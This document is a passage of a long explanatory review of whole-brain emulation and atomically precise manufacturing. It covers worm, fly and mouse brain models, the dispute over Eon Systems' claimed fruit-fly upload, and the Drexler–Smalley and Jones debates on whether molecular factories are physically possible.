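Synapses also change with use. Over a few seconds, a busy synapse may weaken as it runs short of the chemical it releases, and simple equations describe this fairly well. Changes in strength that last minutes, hours or longer probably underlie learning and memory. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes depend more on genes and newly made proteins, and researchers know much less about them.

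In the best-known model of long-term plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. This rule cannot explain the effects of rapid bursts of firing. More elaborate models can, but researchers built them to fit particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory. Researchers do not know whether these models also work for the irregular activity of a brain in ordinary life.

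Scanning more brains would not reveal the rule by which experience changes synapses. To find it, researchers need to see the same synapse before and after a known experience, but synapse-level imaging destroys the tissue, and a second brain has different synapses.

djbinder expects people to differ mostly in their wiring, and the rules for each type of neuron to be much the same in everyone. If so, researchers could work out the rules once, from other brains, and use them with small adjustments in every emulation.

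An emulation's rules for learning would need to be accurate. People who have lost a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that fast signalling is quite robust. Learning seems easier to disturb, since lack of sleep and benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, both impair the formation of new memories. Poor learning rules could therefore leave an emulation confused, as djbinder worries, even if its fast signalling were perfect.

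### Experiments that could find the rules

The most direct approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, preserve them after a set time, and read out their molecules to see how they have changed. Because the readout destroys the neurons, experimenters would stimulate many similar neurons in the same way and preserve them at different times. The results would show how that type of neuron usually changes, although differences between the neurons would make them less precise.

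djbinder estimates that each measurement would cost roughly $30–100, not counting equipment. The total depends on how many measurements the rules require, which nobody knows.

| Number of measurements | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
| 1 million | About $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.5–1 trillion |

The number of measurements could easily be large. Suppose that the rules depended on 1,000 types of neuron, 100 starting conditions, 100 patterns of stimulation and 10 lengths of time. Testing every combination once would take 100 million measurements and cost more than the $4 billion for fast microscopes. Researchers could manage with far fewer if the rules changed smoothly from one condition to the next, or if many types of neuron shared them.

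More money would not remove all the delays, because the neurons take one to three months to mature. Neurons in a dish also may not represent those in a person well, since they lack normal connections, hormones and sleep. Experimenters could check the most important results in living animals.

Simulating the molecules in a synapse on a computer would avoid the need to grow neurons, but djbinder thinks each simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover a few microseconds at most, whereas learning takes minutes or longer. Much better algorithms might eventually make this approach competitive.

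### Which molecules the scan must record

Builders would have to choose which molecules to look for before scanning a brain, because the first scan might leave no usable tissue for a second. The many candidates include receptors, ion channels and gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. Builders may also need to record glial cells and some of the hundreds of neuropeptides, small proteins that can spread between neurons and alter their activity for much longer than ordinary neurotransmitters do. Fluorescent sensors can track only about 12 to 15 of these slow-acting signals in living brains, so researchers often cannot tell how much the others matter.

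Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes noticeably. Researchers would not need to scan the details they could remove without any noticeable effect. This test is sensible only if the detailed model is right to begin with, because simplifying the model cannot reveal that it left out a molecule that matters.

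For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where they can record most of the nervous system and compare each model with a real animal. djbinder would then require at least one complete mouse emulation, and perhaps emulations of several species, before anyone scanned a person. A successful mouse emulation would show that the method works in a mammal, but not that it preserves language or decades-old memories.

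### How anyone would check a human emulation

In small animals, researchers can compare a model with recordings of the brain. The ZAPBench benchmark, for example, gives a model ten seconds of activity from a young zebrafish's brain and scores how well it predicts the next 30 seconds in more than 70,000 neurons. In people, electrodes can record a few thousand neurons at best. Testers could check that a human emulation's overall activity looked normal, but they would have to judge the emulation mostly by what it said and did.

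Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who knew the original person cannot tell the emulation's answers from that person's. In a more careful version, the person could answer thousands of questions before the scan and repeat many of them a month later, since nobody responds exactly the same way twice. If the person's two sets of answers agreed 80% of the time, an emulation that agreed with them 80% of the time would be about as accurate as the test could show, whereas 60% would suggest that something had gone wrong. As the diary example suggests, questions about private memories would be especially useful.

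These tests would work best on the first day. Faults in the rules for learning might take months to appear, and by then testers would have no original to compare the emulation with. Ordinary people also change their opinions, forget things and become happier or sadder over a year. With a large group of emulations, testers could detect a fault that affected the whole group by checking whether such changes were about as common as in living people. But they could not tell whether any one emulation had changed as the person it came from would have.

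## What have digital worms, flies and mice shown so far?

Researchers have built working models of parts of the nervous systems of worms, flies and mice, but nobody has yet emulated any of these animals. The worm and fly models start from complete wiring maps. The largest mouse model is much bigger but combines data from many mice, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Most figures below for maps and recordings come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

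| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | About half | 136 neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | Brain since 2024, brain and nerve cord since 2026 | Tens of thousands | 127,400 neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Nearly 10 million neurons |

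### A worm with a 40-year-old map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, at a cost of roughly $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and about ten complete maps now exist, covering both sexes and five stages of development. Any laptop can run simple models of all 302 neurons. Yet nobody has emulated the worm, which suggests that an emulation needs more than a wiring diagram.

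BAAIWorm, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the most detailed attempts. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), it contains 136 neurons that earlier studies had linked to sensing or movement. Its builders assembled it from data on the neurons' shapes, ion channels, electrical behaviour and connections. This first version had the right structure but unrealistic activity, so they adjusted it until the whole network behaved more like a living worm's. They then connected it to a simulated body in a three-dimensional world, so that its sensing and movement affected each other. The digital worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real one does.

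That is only one behaviour. BAAIWorm leaves out 166 neurons, along with whatever they contribute to feeding, egg-laying and the worm's other activities. It would need at least 272 neurons to meet Zanichelli and colleagues' 90% threshold for a "whole brain". The final adjustment also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model tuned to match some recordings may match them for the wrong reasons.

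*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a similarly narrow model. It captures how the neurons that control movement switch the worm between crawling forwards and reversing, but does not yet cover turns or periods of rest.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored models of various animals from 0 to 3 on ten aspects of realism. No model did well on all ten, and some aspects were missing from every model.

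### A whole fly brain with one simple equation

In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, led by Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung at Princeton, published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons in images of the brain, and hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected the tracing. Another program predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which gives a good idea of whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

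Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of this map with 127,400 neurons into a working model. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation with the same constants. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if incoming signals raise it to −45. One neuron's effect on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them. The researchers took nearly all the constants from earlier work. The only one they could choose freely was the strength of each synapse, which they set to the same value throughout the brain.

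To test the model, the researchers made particular sensory neurons fire and watched where the activity went. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on the fly's mouthparts 100 times a second, the signal reached MN9 in every run. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached MN9 in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

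### How the predictions did in living flies

The researchers then used the model to predict, for each of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, whether activating that type alone would make a fly extend its proboscis. They tested the predictions on real flies, bred so that light activated one type at a time.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
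| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because most of the neurons have no effect on the proboscis. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct and they included 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension.

Over all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106 from the feeding region, the figure was 84%.

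Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that one group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, would discourage feeding, though biologists had thought they attracted flies to food. It also predicted that these neurons could not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. A separate test on grooming involved two groups of touch neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers cleaning, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, whereas someone who only counted the synapses would probably have expected both to.

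The model missed some inhibitory neurons whose activation makes a living fly extend its proboscis. Its neurons never fire without input, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are already active. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. It doesn't include neuropeptides, the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical links between them, or states such as hunger.

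Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's neurons, less than half a percent. The tests therefore covered a few fairly direct routes from sensation to movement, and no test required learning or memory.

Shiu and colleagues note that in the worm, wiring alone predicts poorly how activity spreads, partly because neurons also signal outside their synapses. People who favour simple models sometimes argue that individual neurons matter less in larger brains, where thousands of similar cells share the work. If so, the fly might be a better guide than the worm to how much detail a human emulation needs. But having more neurons helps mainly with random errors, which tend to cancel out. If a model omits a chemical that affects every neuron in a region, its errors for those neurons will all be in the same direction.

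### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

On 7 March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and then eating. In his post, which Human Progress reprinted in *The first multi behavior brain upload*, he said the underlying brain model had 95% accuracy. The next day Andregg, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and was "a real uploaded animal". He acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body and that the fly could not form long-term memories. Millions of people saw the announcement.

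Two days later the company published a much more cautious technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The engineers had combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had already built. The two exchange signals in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or collecting dust, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
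2. The model calculates how the rest of the brain responds.
3. The program reads a handful of neurons that carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into simple commands to turn, walk, groom or feed.
4. Controllers in the virtual body carry out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

The walking controller, not the brain model, coordinates the six legs, and it learned to do this beforehand by imitating real flies. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from brain to body. The engineers used only a few of them, and chose partly by hand which movements to link them to. They compare this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

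The loop also included a second model of the fly's visual system, but Eon Systems concedes that this model's activity was "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the flickering brain beside the fly in the video showed the activity of this visual model. Viewers could easily have thought they were watching the activity that controlled the fly.

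*Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, traces the 91% to the 2024 paper, where it is the share of the 164 tested predictions that proved correct. Those predictions concerned feeding and grooming in a model without a body, so the figure does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves. The article reports finding no 95% figure in that paper, though the number may refer to the 101 correct answers out of 106.

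### What neuroscientists objected to

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a long-standing supporter of uploading, was one of the sharpest critics. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he was also a private adviser to Eon and had advised the company not to claim that it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. In a longer public statement, Hayworth called the video misleading. He said that researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that completing one would take years and possibly decades. He argued that in a real upload, all of the more than 100,000 neurons would show the same activity as in a living fly doing the same things.

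The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected that the virtual body hides the brain model's mistakes. A controller that can already produce walking can turn almost any signal into a plausible step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at any moment. A few lines of ordinary code that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk towards food would have produced much the same video.

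Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He thought that even a random network might make this virtual body walk, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was any better because the company had not published the details. The Transmitter also reported that Eon had joined the parts together using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, but the company describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation.

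Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, which makes the term "upload" much less useful. As of mid-October 2026, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly.

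The engineering may still be useful, because a brain model with a body can be tested on behaviour that unfolds over time. But the virtual fly adds little to the 2024 paper's evidence that emulation works. The shuffling test showed that the link from sugar to feeding depends on the fly's wiring, but Shiu and his colleagues had found that before the model had a body. The walking that makes the video so lifelike came from the controllers.

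### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, which shows that a lifelike walk can prove very little. They turned the worm's 302-neuron connectome into a network with fixed connections and fed it signals from a virtual fly's body. They then put an ordinary artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained that network by deep reinforcement learning to make the legs move like a real fly's.

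The sphinx walked well, coordinating all six legs realistically. This makes no biological sense, because worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Only the artificial network learned. The worm's connectome just had to supply signals varied enough for that network to turn into leg movements.

A realistic walk is therefore likely whether the brain model is good or absurd, so it is weak evidence of the model's quality. An earlier virtual fly supports this conclusion. In Janelia Research Campus' *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, Turaga's team describe a simulated fly that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an artificial network trained to imitate real flies.

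The sphinx has weaknesses as an experiment. The preprint suggests that a random network would have done as well as the worm's connectome, but reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that the researchers had not tried one. Two reviewers also noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side. The artificial network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring, which would make the result less absurd than it looks. One of them doubted that the same approach would work as easily for less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

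These objections matter less for the claim about Eon. Even if the worm's wiring did contribute a useful rhythm, the sphinx would still walk convincingly like a fly without a fly's brain. The comparison is not exact, though, because Eon chose its links mostly by hand and gave the brain model only a few simple commands to control.

Better tests would check for results that a wrong model is unlikely to produce by accident. Shiu's team did this by shuffling the connections and by predicting the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. Carboncopies would also check whether activity inside the model matches activity in the living brain, for example in the circuit that works as the fly's compass. A harder test would be to teach a fly to avoid a certain smell, scan its brain, and see whether the model avoids that smell too. Passing would show that the scan had captured something that particular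 fly had learned. An emulation of a person would have to capture what that person had learned, on a far larger scale.

### Maps that reach the nerve cord

Eon's engineers could not follow signals from the brain to the legs, because the FlyWire map stops at the neck. Most of the neurons that control a fly's legs and wings lie in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Two maps published in 2026 include the nerve cord.

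A connectome of the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in Nature in June. It came from laboratories led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that the neurons that drive muscles and glands take most of their input from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and that long-range connections coordinate these local loops. Local circuits therefore seem to control much of a fly's leg movement, and a model of the brain alone is missing a large part of how the animal moves.

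In September, Google and Janelia published a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It contains about 166,700 neurons. Reports put the number of connections at either 124 million or more than 300 million, presumably because they count different things. The New Indian Express's *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* says the work took about four years.

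Researchers can now compare male and female flies neuron by neuron, but they still have too few maps to know how much wiring varies from one fly to another. This matters for emulating individuals, because a model has to reproduce the differences that make one animal behave differently from another. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the scientists next plan to map young zebrafish and adults of a related group of tiny fish.

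With the new maps, modellers could replace Eon's borrowed walking controller with the fly's own circuits. The maps do not include the muscles, so modellers would still have to work out how strongly each motor neuron activates its muscle. They would also have to find out how a fly's synapses change as it learns.

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to SciTechDaily, the model has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It is far more detailed than Shiu's fly model because it includes each neuron's branches and the electrical signals flowing along them.

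The simulation shows that computers can handle a detailed model of this size, but Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step". The team based it on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions, so it has realistic kinds of neurons in roughly the right places but does not reproduce any individual mouse's wiring. It contains about a seventh of the neurons in a mouse's brain and leaves out everything below the cortex.

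Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to emulating a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a whole mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take around 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip is fast enough, and four to seven of the largest chips in their comparison, with 288 gigabytes each, would have enough memory. More detailed neuron models would need much more.

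The wiring data are much further behind. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This piece is about 0.2% of the brain, and only a small fraction of its neurons have been proofread. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Hayworth thinks a complete map of the mouse brain is probably a decade or more away, although Eon has named the mouse as its next target.

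Recordings are even scarcer. Researchers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but too slowly to see every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. A mouse emulation would therefore depend heavily on rules learned from smaller animals.

### Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and better tools

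Predictions about simulated brains have been wrong before. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain could be ready within ten years. In 2015 the project published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. This was a considerable technical achievement, but the simulation had less than a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

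The Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to found, began in 2013 with European Union backing and a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. The project's leaders then shifted its focus from simulating a human brain to building databases and computing tools for other researchers. The project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

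An eLife reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called Blue Brain a failed mega-project that others should learn from. The reviewer doubted that adding detail to a model necessarily improves our understanding of the brain, or that measurements taken at a single moment are enough to make a simulation work.

People who are more hopeful about emulation reply that the tools have improved enormously. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the state of the field in 2025 with that in 2008:

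- Electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008, and can now record several thousand.
- Microscopes that track calcium in active neurons have gone from a few thousand neurons to about a million in mice, and to most of the brain in young zebrafish.
- Mapping a neuron in recent zebrafish projects costs about $100, compared with $16,500 for the original worm map.
- One graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and newer software can adjust a model's unknown quantities automatically to fit recordings.

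Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so little effort has gone into it.

This is a good reason not to treat Markram's failed prediction as proof that emulation is impossible. The fly maps would have been far too expensive in 2008. But cheaper maps and faster chips help least with finding out what each neuron and synapse does, the problem that has held back worm emulation for 40 years. Researchers need recordings and a wiring map from the same animal to solve it, and such data are still very rare, even for species with complete maps.

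## Is atomically precise manufacturing physically possible?

People who argue about whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is possible often merge three separate claims:

- Physics allows machines that make useful products by holding molecules in position while they react.
- Engineers can get to such machines from the tools they have now.
- The products would be cheap.

APM cannot speed up AI unless it is physically possible, engineers find a way to develop it, and the computers it makes are cheap to build and run. Most of the published argument is about the physics, though some of the best-known critics accept that APM is physically possible and doubt the other claims.

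### Drexler's case for stiff machines

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) made the main technical case that physics allows APM. He designed machine parts out of diamond and similar solids, which are very stiff because their bonds are strong, and assumed the parts would work in a vacuum. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random, so chemists have to rely on some sites being more reactive than others. In Drexler's machines, a conveyor or arm would carry each molecule to the chosen site without it meeting anything else on the way.

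The main threat to this precision is heat. At room temperature the atoms in any solid jiggle constantly, so the tip of an arm wanders around its intended position. If the arm resists movement like a spring of stiffness kₛ, the typical displacement of its tip is

σ = √(kT / kₛ)

where kT is the same thermal energy as in the limit on erasing bits. At room temperature it is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical displacement of 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms is nearly eight times as long, at 0.154 nanometres.

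Displacements follow a bell curve, so large ones quickly become rare as stiffness rises. The last column of the table applies the formula to movement along one axis.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance that the tip is off by a whole bond length at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | About 1 in 60 |
| 5 | 0.029 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.020 | About 4 in 100 trillion |

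Drexler designed an arm 30 nanometres wide and 100 nanometres long, with about 4 million atoms. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he calculated that it might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. His simplest complete system, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate one error in 100 million. At that rate, if placing each atom took one operation, about four in five copies would be perfect. Large products would contain faults even at one error in 10¹⁵, which would leave about 50 billion in a kilogram of diamond (about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms). Drexler therefore relies on spare parts and on designs that keep working when some components fail.

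Small size would make factories faster, as well as computers. Drexler gave Open Philanthropy an example in which molecules a nanometre apart move along a conveyor at 10 centimetres a second, which allows 100 million reactions a second. He cut this to a million a second to allow for everything else a factory has to do. At that rate, he estimated, a factory about a metre across could make enough parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling.

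Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. He used only well-understood physics and cautious estimates to find a lower bound on what future machines could do. He did not choose structures that chemists could make with present tools, a limitation he and Pamlin acknowledge. The calculations are therefore evidence about physics and about how productive a finished factory might be, but hardly evidence that anyone can build one.

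### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued against atomically precise manufacturing in *Scientific American* in 2001. Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". A reaction involves several atoms at once, so he thought a machine would need several "fingers" to control them all. He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

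Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and do not need separate handling. Enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together this way. The letter opens the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, which Baum (2003) introduced for *Chemical & Engineering News*.

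Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but then objected that enzymes work in water and so cannot build anything that is unstable in it. He argued that they could not make crystalline silicon, steel or copper, and that a factory that depended on them could not make a laser or a memory chip. Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries" to do enzyme-like chemistry without water.

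Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and he argued that positioning the ingredients would add control to these methods. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the ingredients, the angle at which they meet or the nearby groups of atoms, or choose a different product.

Smalley objected that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires the atoms to move together along a particular route. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

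Smalley's objection about fingers fails because it was aimed at a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes, is sceptical about APM. Yet in a 2011 interview that Open Philanthropy quotes, he said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the chemistry, and that mechanical force alone can demonstrably drive reactions of single atoms. He does share the worry that the method may work for only a few materials, and he thinks Drexler chose his cleverly.

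Researchers can find out how long the list is only by trying reactions one at a time. A short list might be enough for AI, because building computers does not require steel or titanium and could perhaps be done with one good conductor, one insulator and a reliable switch. Drexler's mechanical computer might need even less, because a single stiff solid could serve for most of its parts.

### What the ribosome proves

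Both men appealed to the ribosome. It proves that a molecular machine can join reactive molecules in a programmed order, at body temperature, despite thermal motion, so any argument that physics forbids this altogether must be wrong. Cells also show that such machinery can be productive. Snodin notes that some bacteria double their mass in about ten minutes, much faster than the three hours Drexler expects a factory to take to produce its own weight.

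The ribosome does not prove that Drexler's machines would work. It is flexible, needs water, and makes only chains of amino acids, most of which then fold into useful shapes, whereas Drexler's machines would be stiff and dry and would build solids such as diamond. They would also have to be far faster and more accurate. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and inserts a wrong one roughly once in every few thousand, while Drexler hopes for a million operations a second and one error in 10¹⁵.

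Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology. Cells use thermal motion, rather than suppressing it, to move molecules and assemble structures, and their machines work because they are soft. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he thinks APM is unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks. Drexler's side can reply that evolution had to work with what cells could already make, so its failure to produce stiff, dry machines is weak evidence that engineers can't make them. This is reasonable, but it also means that there is no working example in nature of the kind of machine Drexler wants.

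### Jones on surfaces, thermal noise and friction

Jones is probably the most useful critic, because he read *Nanosystems* closely and accepts much of it. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he wrote that the book has no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and that its proposals do not obviously break physical laws. He objects that many vital components are "black boxes" whose insides nobody has worked out, and that later research has overtaken some of the estimates. Another post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, lists his doubts and research that might resolve each one. In the comments on that post, he said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would award $2 million for these preliminary studies.

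Jones's first objection is that the parts might not keep their shape. Much of the material in a gear a few nanometres wide is at or near the surface, and surface atoms often rearrange themselves into a more stable pattern. Some small diamond clusters, for example, are most stable with a graphite-like coating. A part could still be usable if changing its shape took a lot of energy, but someone has to calculate how much. Moriarty, commenting on Jones's blog, conceded that diamond with hydrogen bonded to its surface is one of the few materials that avoid the problem. This helps the case for Drexler's main design, but it also supports Smalley's suspicion that few materials would work.

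Thermal noise affects the whole machine as well as the tip of the arm. Jones agrees with Drexler's formula, but points out that *Nanosystems* applies it to a single design, a molecular positioner. In a real machine, the supports would wobble too. Suppose an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre stands on a mounting of the same stiffness. Their combined stiffness is 5 newtons per metre, and by the formula the chance of an error of one bond length becomes about two million times as high. Designers can compensate by making everything stiffer. Freitas and Merkle use the same formula in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* to check the shell that supports their design. Jones wants simulations of a complete mechanism in which every part, including the mounting, is free to move.

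Friction is the objection with the most direct evidence. Surfaces matter more as machines shrink, and many devices that engineers have tried to miniaturise towards the nanoscale fail because their parts rub or stick. Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have known about sticking since 1959, when Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and that Drexler later worked out which symmetrical bearings should slide easily. Jones accepts that clean diamond surfaces should have very low friction by everyday standards. But where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations of sliding surfaces, the estimates were much too low. The extra heat from friction would also make the parts more likely to change shape. Having known about the problem for decades does not answer this objection, because the disagreement is about how much friction there would be.

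Jones also doubts that the factory could keep its vacuum clean while taking in raw materials and sending out products. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but they let some wrong ones through, and a stray molecule of water or oxygen could permanently damage Drexler's machinery. *Nanosystems* proposes a series of sorting stages. If each stage let through one wrong molecule in 1,000, and the stages failed independently, five stages would let through only one in 10¹⁵. This is encouraging, but when Jones wrote, nobody had designed a stiff pump of this kind in atomic detail. He had the same complaint about the motor, which *Nanosystems* describes only in outline.

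Jones repeated several of his objections in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, and argued that machines that worked only in a cold vacuum would have almost no economic importance. This claim seems too strong for a factory, because its finished products could leave the vacuum, and chip makers already do much of their work in vacuum chambers. Freitas and Merkle called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" in a letter that appears in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*.

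The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Supporters of the diamond approach acknowledge in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* that engineers must overcome a great many technical challenges to demonstrate that it is feasible. Jones does not claim that any of the challenges he raises is impossible to meet. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely it is that all the challenges can be solved, as a factory would require.

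### The National Academies review of 2006

The US Congress asked for an official opinion, and a National Academies committee gave one in 2006 in a wider review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee wrote four pages on what it called "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing". Open Philanthropy quotes the most important passages.

The committee did not identify any specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it found the feasibility of his ideas hard to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated experimentally. It placed his work outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which engineers eventually did, and with modern studies of space elevators,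 which nobody has built.

The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such factories could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theoretical models.

Drexler has stressed that the committee found no fundamental problem with his analysis. He also says its members worked amid widespread hostility to APM, and that the recommendation to fund research disappeared from the report's executive summary. His description of the finding is fair, but finding no error in a calculation does not confirm its result. The quantities the committee considered unpredictable also determine whether a factory would be useful. Error rates and speed affect how much the factory could make, and energy efficiency affects what the products would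 cost.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been much more dismissive in 2004. They reported that most scientists believed a mechanical self-copying nano-robot to be impossible, and relied partly on Smalley's "fingers" objection. They mainly criticized the roaming assemblers in Drexler's first book, so it is unclear how much of their criticism applies to the factories in *Nanosystems*.

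### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2015

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy investigated APM as a possible source of global catastrophe and published the results in June 2015. He interviewed Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Adam Marblestone and Chris Phoenix. Marblestone worked on neurobiology tools at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and advised Open Philanthropy. Phoenix had co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the technology's risks. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford.

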